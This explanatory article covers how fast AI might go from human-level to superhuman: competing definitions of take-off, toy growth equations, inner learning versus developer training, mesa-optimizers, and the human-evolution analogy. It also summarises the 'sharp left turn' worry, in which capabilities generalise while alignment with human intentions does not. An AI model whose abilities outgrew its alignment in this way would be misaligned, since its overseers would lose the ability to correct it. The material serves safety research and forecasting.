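# AI take-off speed: how fast AI could go from subhuman to superhuman, and what sets the rate

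## What does take-off speed mean, and what counts as fast?

AI take-off is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Take-off speed is how quickly this happens in calendar time. A faster take-off would give governments, companies and researchers less time to notice the change and respond. Thirty years would allow time for legislation, safety research and trial and error, while in thirty hours people could rely only on what they had already prepared.

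Estimates cover nearly that whole span, partly because people disagree about how AI will develop and partly because they use the same words for different quantities.

### Capability and economic output

The best-known definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom measured the clock time between a roughly human-level machine and one with "strong superintelligence", meaning far more intelligence than all of present-day humanity combined. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a 2020 catalogue of competing definitions, gives Bostrom's ranges as decades or centuries for a slow take-off, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes, hours or days for a fast one. Bostrom chose these ranges based on how people could respond. In a slow take-off, institutions can react, and developers can test each slightly stronger system before they build the next.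 In a fast one, events inside a single project may settle the outcome before anyone else can act.

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, use different thresholds from Bostrom, counting months as fast and years as slow. A six-month take-off is therefore moderate for Bostrom and fast for them, so these labels are of little use unless the writer also gives a duration.

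Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to measure take-off speed by economic growth. Under his test, a take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and fast if the one-year doubling arrives without an earlier four-year doubling. The world economy takes more than twenty years to double at about 3 percent growth a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one requires 100 percent, so even Christiano's slow take-off would be an economic upheaval. Output might also never double within a year, even in a world with superintelligent machines.

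In an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo applied the four-to-one ratio to the past. He searched estimates of gross world product for any doubling that took *n* years when no earlier doubling had taken 4*n* years or less, and found only two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also appears to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, with no known doubling in as few as 24,000 years before that, though records for that era are sparse. The Industrial Revolution is not on the list, so it was slow by this measure.

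The same take-off can be fast by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's. Suppose that between 2030 and 2034 AI systems that still fall short of people in important ways spread through offices, laboratories and factories, and world output doubles. At the end of 2034 a company builds the first system that matches people across the board, and three days later its successor is strongly superintelligent. Bostrom's definition counts this as fast because it measures only those three days, which come after most of the economic change. Christiano's counts it as slow because world output finished doubling over four years before any one-year doubling began.

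The mismatch can run the other way too. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, point out that the definitions diverge if capability rises quickly inside laboratories before anyone deploys the results. Output can also lag when deployment is prompt, simply because AI starts from a small share of the economy. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this case, and a reply beneath it works through the arithmetic. Assume that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Set human output at 1 and let AI output, *a*, grow by a factor of *g* each year. The economy then doubles within a year once

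1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = 1/(*g* − 2).

If AI output triples every year, the one-year doubling begins when *a* = 1, that is, when AI produces as much as people do. Four years earlier it produced 1/81 as much, so the economy has almost doubled by then. Ordinary human growth makes up the small shortfall, so the take-off just counts as slow. If AI output grows tenfold a year, the doubling begins at *a* = 1/8, when AI has added only an eighth to the economy, and the take-off is fast. Tripling is roughly the dividing line in this simple model. Unlike in this model, people and machines in real economies often make each other more productive, and the reply gives this as a reason to expect a slower take-off.

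Because of such cases, Sarma and colleagues use "take-off" only for the growth of capabilities and "diffusion" for their spread through the economy. This separation is sensible when asking what sets the rate, because regulation, liability and slow reorganisation within firms can hold back diffusion for years without delaying a laboratory's next model.

### Speed, continuity and the date of arrival

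Continuity is separate from speed. Progress is continuous if it passes through every intermediate level of ability without skipping any. Abilities that grew tenfold every month without a break would be continuous and extremely fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a 2023 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than its neighbours but the slope is still too steep to ski safely.

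Katja Grace of AI Impacts suggested measuring a discontinuity by how many years of progress, at the past rate, a single advance delivers at once. If scores on some test have risen by two points a year and one new system adds twenty, the jump is worth ten years. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* similarly defines a continuous take-off as one that roughly follows the extrapolation of past progress, with no single project getting far ahead of the others. The weakness of this approach is that the answer depends on which period one extrapolates from. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a forecaster in 1800 who extended the eighteenth-century trend would have found the Industrial Revolution discontinuous, even though it took decades.

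A person can doubt one of these two properties and still think the other is possible, as the economist Robin Hanson did. He doubted that any one AI project would outstrip the rest of the world, so people have classed him as "slow". But he also argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double on a timescale of months.

The word "slow" has also caused confusion by suggesting that human-level AI will arrive late. Forecasters discuss the arrival date under the name "timelines", and it is separate from take-off speed. Human-level AI could arrive in 2028 and take fifteen years to become superintelligent, or arrive in 2060 and take a week. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, the LessWrong writer Raemon complains that readers hear "slow take-off" and assume they have more time. Raemon weakly expects the opposite. In a smooth take-off, early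 and mediocre AI already helps to build better AI, so the whole process may finish sooner than one in which AI contributes little until the end. If Raemon is right, smoothness and arrival date are related, because the early help that removes a sudden jump can also bring the date forward.

### Where "human level" begins

Any measure of elapsed time needs a starting point, and "human level" is an imprecise one because machines don't acquire abilities in the order and proportion that people do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, describes the capabilities of leading systems as "jagged": the systems matched or exceeded experts on standardised tests in law, chemistry and other subjects, but failed at some basic tasks and struggled with unfamiliar interfaces. Even within one kind of work, the comparison can depend on the time allowed.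 Sarma and colleagues describe tests from 2024 in which AI agents outperformed human experts on short research-engineering tasks, but the humans gained more from extra hours. Agents have become much stronger since then, but it is still difficult to name one moment when a system "reaches human level".

The measured length of a take-off depends on the starting point. A system that reaches human level at its weakest skill will already be far past it at many others, so the same take-off will look much shorter measured from that moment than from when the first economically important skill reached human level.

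Some researchers therefore replace the phrase with explicit milestones. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, he expected this to take about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. The same forecast therefore gives a take-off of about four years counted from the 20 percent mark, but at most one year counted from the 100 percent mark. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models limits on AI development, measures from an "Automated Coder", a model that automates machine-learning engineering, to a model that surpasses human scientists in every domain. It uses an estimate of 18 months at full speed from the AI Futures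 Project, a forecasting group. That figure and Davidson's three years measure different intervals, so neither corrects the other.

Tobias Baumann would drop thresholds and track the share of world economic activity that autonomous AI systems account for. This avoids the question of when a system with uneven abilities counts as human-level, but the measure again depends on how quickly AI spreads through the economy.

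### How developers make a model and put it to use

The factors that could make AI more capable depend on how current systems acquire their abilities. Most are built on a neural network, a very large mathematical function that passes its input through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and together the weights determine what the network produces from a given input. Developers start with more or less random weights and use a training procedure to adjust them, rather than setting them by hand.

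Pretraining is the longest part of that procedure. The network receives a passage from a huge collection of text and code and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The training program compares those probabilities with what actually came next and adjusts the weights to make the right continuation slightly more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, which requires it to capture a lot about grammar, facts, programming and how arguments are structured.

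Developers then train the model further on selected examples, a step called fine-tuning, and on tasks with a score. Training by score is reinforcement learning. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, set out its standard form: an agent observes the state of its surroundings, a policy with adjustable parameters gives each available action a probability, and the surroundings return a numerical reward. The agent's aim is the highest expected return,

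*G* = *R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + …,

where each *R* is a reward and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a language model that writes programs, the parameters are the weights, the actions are the pieces of text it writes, and the reward might be 1 if the finished program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The training procedure changes the weights so that text of the kind that earned rewards becomes more likely.

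In ordinary use, the developers leave the model's weights fixed. The model is then a function from context to output, which *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) writes as *y* = LM(*c*). The context *c* is everything the model receives for one calculation, such as instructions, documents and the conversation so far. The context window is the maximum size of the context. Because the weights don't change, a fact from yesterday's conversation affects today's answer only if something puts it back into the context.

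The harness is the code around the model that manages its tools, memory and search. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, uses the formula "agent = model + harness". The harness repeatedly sends the model a context, reads the output, carries out any action the output specifies, such as opening a file or running a program, and adds the result to the context for the next call. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both made for software work, are harnesses in this sense, as *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) notes. A better harness can make an agent more capable without changing the model's weights. More computation per answer can too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from computation at the time of use and from training after pretraining, rather than from larger models alone.

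### Outer training and inner adaptation

Outer training is the pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that developers run to change a model's weights. Inner adaptation is learning that the trained system does itself while it works.

An AI agent might start one morning on a payments company's private code, none of which was in its training data. At nine o'clock, an employee asks it to fix an error in refunds. The agent searches the files, reads a dozen of them, makes a change and runs the company's tests. They fail because the company stores amounts in cents and the agent's change treats them as dollars. With the error message in its context, the agent passes the tests on its next attempt and adds a line about cents to a file of notes. Over the following hours, it learns which tests are unreliable, where the tax rules are and which old module employees avoid changing. At four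 o'clock, it completes a request similar to the first in a few minutes, even though its weights haven't changed since the morning.

The agent still improved. Part of the improvement was in-context learning, which means performing better because of information in the model's input, without any change to the weights. Part came from the harness, which can preserve working context and fetch relevant pieces of a repository, as *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes. The notes also contributed, and they matter most the next morning, when the agent begins with a fresh context. If the harness loads the notes, the agent starts with the rule about cents, but it has to rediscover anything it didn't write down. Retention is how much of this learning survives into later tasks and later models, and a file of notes does not guarantee it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) observes that a memory can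 accumulate experience without indicating which parts are relevant to the current task.

Outer training could also produce these improvements. With its customers' permission, the developer might gather records of many thousands of such working days, select the successful ones and train its next model on them. That takes far longer than an afternoon, but it benefits every copy of the new model, while the payments agent's discoveries help only one company, on the day the agent makes them.

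An agent might also update its own weights as it works. This would still be inner adaptation, because the distinction depends on who runs the learning and when, not on where the results are stored. Khetarpal and colleagues describe the ideal as a continual learner, which learns online from an endless stream of tasks with no fixed training set, builds new skills on old ones and keeps its earlier abilities. They contrast this with learning in distinct phases, such as pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Developers can also use outer training to improve inner adaptation, by rewarding a model for how quickly it masters unfamiliar tasks.

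### Two sources of speed

Bostrom expressed the pace of take-off as a ratio, which *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of the relevant chapter, gives as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve that way. The ratio of the two can't be used to make a forecast, because neither quantity has an agreed unit, but it does draw attention to where the effort comes from. As long as people supply most of the effort, it can grow only about as fast as laboratories can hire and build. AI could lift that limit in two ways.

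If an AI agent's own learning became quick, broad and lasting enough, the agent could gain ability faster than its developers' training adds it. Even if its weights stayed fixed, they would be a poor guide to what it could do a month later. Nate Soares's "sharp left turn" is a well-known version of this worry, in which abilities suddenly generalise widely but alignment with human intentions does not.

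The other source is AI that speeds up AI research. The improvement can still come through ordinary outer training, with AI doing more and more of the work that leads to the next model. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of technological progress into years or months. For AI research, the result depends heavily on how much improvement each further doubling of research effort produces. An agent would draw on both sources if it spent its day learning an AI company's code, as the payments agent learned its customer's, and then used what it had learned to improve the next training run.

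## Why might a system's own learning outrun its training?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced the idea of a sharp left turn in his 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*. He expected some team eventually to build an AI that generalises far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He thought it would probably not need practice at its most impressive feats, just as people reached the moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering.

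Soares's prediction that alignment would fail at the same time is a separate claim. He also distinguished the turn from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself and so becomes better at redesigning itself. Humans can't redesign their own brains, yet they outperform every other animal at most things.

Soares described the result in more detail than the process behind it. Other writers have since proposed a mechanism, in which the system does much of its learning outside the developers' training procedure. The argument then runs:

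1. Outer training produces a system that can itself learn.
2. That system gains more per month from its own learning than from outer training.
3. Its gains accumulate.
4. The gains apply across many kinds of work.

Conclusion: capability rises sharply during a short stretch of training or use.

Each of the four claims could be false while the others are true. For example, an agent that learns quickly but forgets everything overnight would not improve from one day to the next. If it remembered everything but learned only about one country's tax code, it would improve only at tax work.

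### How training can produce a learner

Outer training rewards good results however the network produces them, and one way to produce them is search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the model. The paper calls the training procedure that produced the model the base optimizer. The definition of a mesa-optimizer concerns the internal process, so useful behaviour is not enough. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't qualify because its designer did the search for a good shape.

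Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain why varied tasks favour such systems. Suppose there are *N* kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. The base optimizer has *P* bits of optimization power, where one bit is enough to halve the set of policies still under consideration. It could spend all of them on tuning ready-made responses, which would give each kind of task *P*/*N* bits. Or it could spend *c*(*x*) bits on finding a model that does *x* bits of searching for itself each time it meets a task. Every task would then receive

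(*P* − *c*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

bits in total. The base optimizer has to divide its tuning among all *N* kinds of task, but the model can devote its own *x* bits entirely to the task in front of it.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that *P* is 1,000 bits and that finding a model able to do 10 bits of searching takes 400 of them, which leaves 600 to divide among the tasks. With ten kinds of task, ready-made responses give each one 100 bits, and the searching model gives it 60 + 10 = 70. With a hundred kinds, ready-made responses give each one 10 bits, and the searching model gives it 6 + 10 = 16. The searching model is better once there are more than forty kinds of task. Real tasks overlap, so tuning helps more than it does in this example, and the true crossover would come later.

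A bias towards simple solutions can also favour search. A list of every turn through a long maze takes more space than a general method for solving mazes, so a training procedure with this bias might find the general method even if it trained on only one maze. But search uses time and computation whenever the model runs, so a penalty on slow answers favours ready-made responses. Training also proceeds by small adjustments, most of which have to improve performance, and a partly built search algorithm may not improve it.

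A system can search without learning, so search alone isn't enough to support the argument. A chess program that examines thousands of moves on every turn may play its hundredth game no better than its first.

A standard problem in reinforcement learning shows how a model with fixed weights can improve with experience. The model gets a hundred pulls on ten slot machines with unknown odds, and every new episode brings ten different machines. Because the best machine changes each time, training can only store a method in the weights, such as trying every machine a few times, keeping track of the payouts, then concentrating on the best. The model's choices then improve during an episode as results accumulate in its memory or context.

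Researchers disagree about whether to call this a learning algorithm, since any competent player responds to what it observes. Such a system might also do no explicit search, which would make it an inner learner but not a mesa-optimizer. For take-off speed, the label matters less than how much unfamiliar material the system can learn.

### Why the inner learner could be faster

An inner learner can respond sooner than the outer training process. Reinforcement learning has no reward to use until the model has acted, and on a long task the reward may come only at the end. Hubinger and colleagues note that the base optimizer can change a policy only after it has acted, while a mesa-optimizer can adjust its actions immediately in a new situation. Developers could narrow this gap by updating the weights after every action.

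An inner learner can also use richer feedback than the training procedure does. Suppose the payments agent that confused cents with dollars had 1,000 equally likely places to look for the fault. If it tried them one at a time and learned only whether the tests passed, it would need about 500 attempts on average. With an error message that identifies the faulty line, it can succeed on the next attempt. But if the training procedure receives only a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of the day, it gets at most one bit of information. It has to use that bit to adjust the probabilities of hundreds of actions, most of which had little to do with the outcome.

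An inner learner can be fast partly because it is specialised. A training algorithm that works for robots, strategy games and language can assume very little about any of them, so it needs a great many examples. A network trained on thousands of slightly different simulated robot hands may adapt to a new hand within a few movements, because it only has to work out which sort of hand it is controlling. That skill is useless in a strategy game, so fast adaptation within one family of tasks is weak evidence that the system would adapt as fast elsewhere, and the argument requires learning that is both fast and broad.

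Outer training has the advantage of scale, because developers can run thousands of episodes at once and pass the combined result to every copy of the model. If an inner learner needs only a hundredth as many examples, but the training procedure gets through a thousand times as many per day, outer training still takes less time. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how fast outer training can be. According to Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, the program reached a superhuman level after three days of games against itself, with no human games to learn from. This was outer training because the developers' procedure was changing the weights throughout, though people sometimes cite it as a case of a machine teaching itself.

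### Learning without new data

An inner learner would also need to be able to improve without human examples, as AlphaGo Zero did. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls this ability autonomous learning and has given the fullest recent account of it. He imagines mathematicians who spend a month shut in a building with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody has given them new data.

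Byrnes breaks the process into generation, selection and open-ended accumulation. The mathematicians generate ideas, select the ones that work and build on those to generate more. Evolution and science follow the same pattern. A system that only generates ideas can still be very useful if people do the selecting, but progress then depends on how fast those people work.

Selection is easy to automate when a program can check the result. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also played chess, had a built-in simulator that detected checkmate, so it could always identify the winner. Proof checkers such as Lean can similarly check formal mathematical proofs. No program can check a legal strategy or a plan for running a business in the same way. In those fields people rely partly on experiment and partly on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with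 everything else. Mathematicians relied on discernment for centuries before proof checkers existed, and their discernment improved with practice.

A system can learn from its own output only if it is better at judging answers than at writing them. It can then write a hundred answers, pick the best few and learn from those. If its judgement is no better than its writing, the selection is close to random and the system mostly reinforces its existing mistakes.

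Byrnes partly accepts the objection that people don't have much discernment either. Philosophy, economics and military strategy have no reliable way to settle who is right, and a cynic could say that they don't reliably make progress. But he thinks the objection goes too far, because some scientists get far more lasting insight than others from the same amount of measurement, and the data that would answer a question often already exist in badly analysed papers. He therefore rejects counting an AI's experiments as a way to estimate how far it has advanced beyond human knowledge.

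His examples show that good judgement reduces the number of experiments a researcher needs, but each experiment still takes time. A trial of a slow-acting drug takes as long for a brilliant investigator as for a mediocre one. Autonomous learning could therefore be much faster in mathematics and programming than in medicine, even for a system with excellent judgement.

When Byrnes set out this account in 2025, he thought accumulation was what AI most clearly lacked. A person who realises that a belief is wrong can remove it from memory for good. Publicly available models at the time could correct a belief only within a context window, or through further training by their developers.

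### Gains, losses and a threshold

A simple equation, meant only as an illustration, shows why accumulation matters so much. Let *K* be a system's capability, measured in units of what outer training adds in one month, and let

d*K*/d*t* = *u* + *aK* − *fK*.

Here *u* is how much outer training adds per month, *a* is the rate at which the system's existing capability produces further gains, and *f* is the rate at which it loses capability. The system could lose capability by forgetting, when a context ends, or when a new model replaces the old one without any of its notes. The term *aK* reflects an assumption that more capable systems learn more.

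Set *u* = 1 and *f* = 0.5. A system that learned nothing for itself would rise to *K* = 2 and stay there, since at that level it would lose as much each month as training added. With *a* = 0.4 the system levels off at *K* = 10. With *a* = 0.6 it grows without limit and eventually doubles about every seven months, because ln 2/(0.6 − 0.5) ≈ 6.9. Starting from zero, the two systems develop as follows:

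| Months | *K* with *a* = 0.4 | *K* with *a* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 23 |
| 24 | 9.1 | 100 |
| 36 | 9.7 | 356 |

The difference might seem minor after three months, but after three years one system is about 37 times as capable as the other.

At *K* = 10, the system that levels off gains 4 units a month from its own learning and 1 from outer training, but it loses 5 to forgetting. A system's own learning can therefore add four times as much as outer training and still leave it with no net progress, if it forgets quickly enough.

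Retention matters as much as learning speed, because long-run growth depends only on the difference between *a* and *f*. Reducing the loss rate *f* from 0.5 to 0.3 while *a* stays at 0.4 has the same effect as raising *a* from 0.4 to 0.6. A company could push a system over the threshold by giving it a better memory, even if the underlying model learned no faster.

Crossing the threshold between levelling off and growing forever would not necessarily produce a fast take-off, because the speed of growth changes smoothly across it. With *a* = 0.51, capability would grow without limit, but its doubling time would approach almost six years. Byrnes also expects a less abrupt change than "sharp left turn" suggests. He thinks the change from current systems to ones that learn autonomously will probably take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

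The model's least realistic assumption is that *a* is constant. A system may learn the easy things first, so each further gain may take more work. If its own gains grew only with the square root of *K*, losses proportional to *K* would always catch up eventually, and capability would level off. But if the system also got better at learning, *a* would rise over time and growth would be faster than exponential. We can't tell from the equation which of these is right.

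The loss rate depends largely on where a system stores what it learns. Storing it in the weights makes it part of the model, but the changes can damage skills the model already has. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) call learning new skills without this damage a fundamental challenge. They note that reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts reduces the forgetting but needs an explicit reward function, which is often unavailable. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports more optimism at Anthropic, where chief executive Dario Amodei thought the problem might be easier than it seemed and researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

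Notes and long contexts don't change the weights, so they can't damage old skills in this way. People disagree about whether notes and contexts can hold real understanding. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes (2026) imagines training a language model on data with no trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and then putting several linear algebra textbooks into its context. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't extend the subject or answer difficult questions that the books don't already answer.

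His reason is that the model processes its context through a fixed number of layers before it produces each word or piece of a word, which limits how many steps of reasoning can build on one another in a single pass. To understand eigenvectors, for example, it has to understand matrices and then matrix multiplication, all within one pass. It can write itself notes, but on the next pass those notes are just more pages of a textbook it doesn't understand. A human student has the same textbook and can also take notes, but her brain changes over weeks of study, so pages she once couldn't understand become easy.

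A reader replied to Byrnes that written text lets later passes build on earlier ones. A model might work out what a matrix is over many passes, then write an explanation so well suited to itself that its first few layers could absorb it at once. Reinforcement learning could reward models for writing such explanations. The reader conceded that current models were bad at this, but added that an AI might not need to master anything as unfamiliar as linear algebra to automate AI research, since its training already covers most of the relevant concepts. Byrnes answered that no explanation would fit all the necessary steps into one pass. Nobody had run the experiment when they discussed it.

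The reader's case is more convincing for facts and procedures than for new concepts. The payments agent can use the line about cents the next morning because it already understands currencies and programs. A note that relied on several ideas absent from the agent's training would be much harder to use. If that is right, a system could retain almost everything it learned about a company's code but little of a new branch of science, and no single value of *f* would describe it.

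### One general ability or many separate ones

Fast learning by a specialist system would lead to a take-off if the gains applied across many kinds of work. Soares argues that they would, because very different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. He compares general competence to a well that a system slides into once training pushes it far enough, and its abilities then improve in fields it never trained on.

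Robin Hanson thinks different fields have much less to share. *Irreducible Detail*, an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, starts with subjects where general theories are useful but leave out most of what people want to predict. Economic theory explains why innovation raises growth, but it can't easily identify the next important invention. Cryptographers have general principles too, but breaking a particular code depends mostly on detailed knowledge of codes and their weaknesses. Hanson believes intelligence is similar. A brain is smart mainly because it contains many powerful tools, none of them fully general, and combines several of them for each task. Capable software is built the same way. Organising the parts better helps a little, but having more and better parts helps much more, and each part is expensive.

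If Hanson is right, no single discovery would make a system suddenly good at everything. Progress in one field would do little for the others, so the system would have to learn each new ability separately. Hanson was mainly arguing against "foom", a scenario in which one small project rapidly outgrows the rest of the world, but his objection also applies to an inner learner.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated Hanson at length about foom, saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson's view. Go players had developed openings and tactics over centuries and taught them to children. AlphaGo Zero used none of that knowledge, had a simpler design than its predecessor, and played better. Yudkowsky argued that if Hanson were right, accumulated human knowledge should have been a barrier to such rapid progress. He conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, but noted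 that people had the same rules and still needed centuries to learn to play well.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple and powerful tools, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Programs for sorting lists are superhuman too. People solve most practical problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and one more tool doesn't change that. He suggested looking instead at how complex the most broadly capable systems are, beginning with the human brain.

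The Go result is good evidence that accumulated human knowledge can be a poor guide to how long a machine needs to learn something. It is weak evidence about learning across many domains, because AlphaGo Zero learned one game with perfect feedback, and its skill at Go didn't help it with anything else.

A better reply to Hanson is that ability does consist of many pieces, but a system could be general by picking up specialised skills quickly wherever it needed them, even if no single insight supplied them all. People are general in this sense, since they acquire their mental tools for organic chemistry or contract law by learning. The system's progress would then depend on how long each skill took to acquire. Skills it could practise on a computer might take very little time. Skills that depend on how customers behave or how a material ages would take longer, however well the system learned.

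The equation gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose the system with *a* = 0.6 must divide both its own time and its developers' training equally among ten fields that have nothing in common. Within each field, *u* falls to 0.1 and *a* to 0.06, while *f* remains 0.5. Total capability levels off at about 2.3, barely above the 2 that outer training would achieve alone. If every lesson carried over to all ten fields, the same system would grow without limit. Ten copies, each working full time in one field, would also grow, but they would be ten specialists unless they could combine what they had learned.

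Soares and Hanson have both said what might change their minds. For Soares, it would be a better technical understanding of intelligence, or AI passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he couldn't say in advance which ones. He admits that people who are sceptical now will probably remain so until it is too late, because he thinks most of the early evidence is already in. Hanson's conditions are easier to check. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he names unusually large and sudden innovations in AI, and evidence that human brains differ from those of other primates in some important architectural feature.

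## Does human evolution show that this can happen?

Some people who expect a system's own learning to outpace its training believe this has already happened once, in human evolution. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection produced many animals that learn during their lifetimes. Humans, one of those species, then began to gain abilities much faster than natural selection had ever added them. Soares has this case in mind when he predicts that AI will master fields that let it reshape the world "in the way that humans reshape the world and chimps don't".

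In the analogy, natural selection corresponds to outer training, because it changes a species slightly each generation according to which animals leave more offspring. Learning within a lifetime, and the culture that passes on what is learned, correspond to inner adaptation. The premise is that human ability rose enormously in too short a time for genes to have changed much. The conclusion is that AI training could also produce a learner whose own gains far exceed anything further training adds.

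### How short the time was

The human line separated from that of chimpanzees a few million years ago. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) dates the earliest known stone tools to about 3.3 million years ago, the first hand-axes to about 1.75 million years ago, and the use of fire to at least 780,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* appears in the fossil record around 300,000 years ago, around the same time as the tools of the Middle Stone Age, according to *Longstanding behavioural stability in West Africa extends to the Middle Pleistocene*.

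Stone tools survive well enough to compare across the whole period. The anthropologists Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps needed to make each kind. As a baseline, they used the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, stones that inexperienced people had flaked, and stones flaked at random. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives their results:

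| Period | Steps to make a tool |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1 to 6 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

The first range lies within the baseline and the second barely exceeds it. Paige and Perreault conclude that cumulative culture, in which people build on each other's techniques, began about 600,000 years ago.

But 600,000 years is about 30,000 twenty-year generations, which is plenty of time for genetic change. Our species didn't exist for the first half of that period. Key describes how genetic and cultural change probably drove each other. Tools and cooking made food easier to chew and digest, so people could manage with smaller teeth and guts, and the energy saved could support a larger brain. A larger brain could then manage more complicated hunting and toolmaking. Much of this is still conjecture, but we can't credit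 the early gains to culture alone, because brains were also changing.

The premise is much safer for the 12,000 years since agriculture began, which is only about 600 generations. Genes did change in that time, and herding peoples evolved the ability to digest milk as adults, but changes of this kind don't explain cities or spacecraft. In that period, at least, almost all the gains came from what people learned and passed on.

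But the analogy doesn't give a duration for an AI take-off. Twelve thousand years is short compared with the history of natural selection, but very long compared with anything developers do. At most, human history shows that an inner process can be many times faster than the outer process that produced it.

### Whether natural selection overlooked culture

Christiano replied to the analogy in 2018, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes his argument at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano argued that natural selection wasn't selecting for the abilities that made humans powerful. A chimpanzee's success has little to do with designing technology or accumulating knowledge, so a simple change might have made chimpanzees much better at both without natural selection favouring it. The benefits of culture also go mostly to the group, while natural selection acts mainly on individuals,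 who gain very little by passing their knowledge on. When circumstances changed and culture became advantageous, human ability could rise abruptly because natural selection had not yet made the easy improvements.

Developers, on the other hand, judge their systems by usefulness throughout development. If a simple change makes AI more useful, they have a reason to adopt it as soon as they find it. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to increase fairly smoothly, even if features that nobody selects for change abruptly.

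In Yudkowsky and Christiano's (2021) dialogue, Yudkowsky agreed that selecting for general ability should change the curve somewhat. But he pointed out that natural selection never favoured nuclear engineering in humans either. Brains that had evolved to chip hand-axes and outwit rivals could also do physics, chemistry and metallurgy. If a fairly small number of new genes made an ape capable of all those fields at once, then some small changes in design must produce very large gains in breadth, whether the selection is natural or human. He also complained that Christiano had shown only that AI development differs from evolution, which doesn't establish that AI progress will be smooth.

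Yudkowsky's inference is weaker if the breadth of human abilities didn't come from individual brains. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* raises the possibility that humans succeed because of superior group intelligence, through innovations such as language. A person who grew up without access to other people's knowledge would not work out much metallurgy. On this view, the breadth came from a growing stock of discoveries, which the genetic changes allowed people to access. Language models already have access to much of that stock from pretraining, so they can't improve again by gaining that access.

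AI Impacts also infers from Christiano's view that someone who selected for human-like success all along should be able to make agents with chimpanzee-sized brains that are like humans but somewhat worse. Language models fit this prediction fairly well, since successive versions have been useful for a wide range of work but still worse than people at parts of it.

Ngo reduces the disagreement to two questions. The first is whether simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. He counts a change as simple if perhaps 100,000 years of moderate selection for early forms of culture could have produced it, and he put the chance of a yes at 50 percent. The second is whether developers will keep pursuing all the simple but powerful changes to AI, and he put the chance of that at 30 percent.

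Ngo considers three explanations for why chimpanzees have so little culture, and roughly estimates the probability that each is the most important. He gives 45 percent to Christiano's explanation, that natural selection didn't directly favour cultural skills. A new word is useless without a listener, and a listener may be deceived or may give nothing in return. But Ngo notes that other forms of cooperation have overcome such obstacles, often by starting among relatives.

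He gives 40 percent to the possibility that culture isn't very useful until a species has other abilities. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, a chain of learners lasts ten links on average before an error breaks it. At 95 percent, it lasts twenty. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more useful, and even a breeder who had selected for culture from the start would have seen a sharp rise. He gives the remaining 15 percent to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to evolve before other abilities do.

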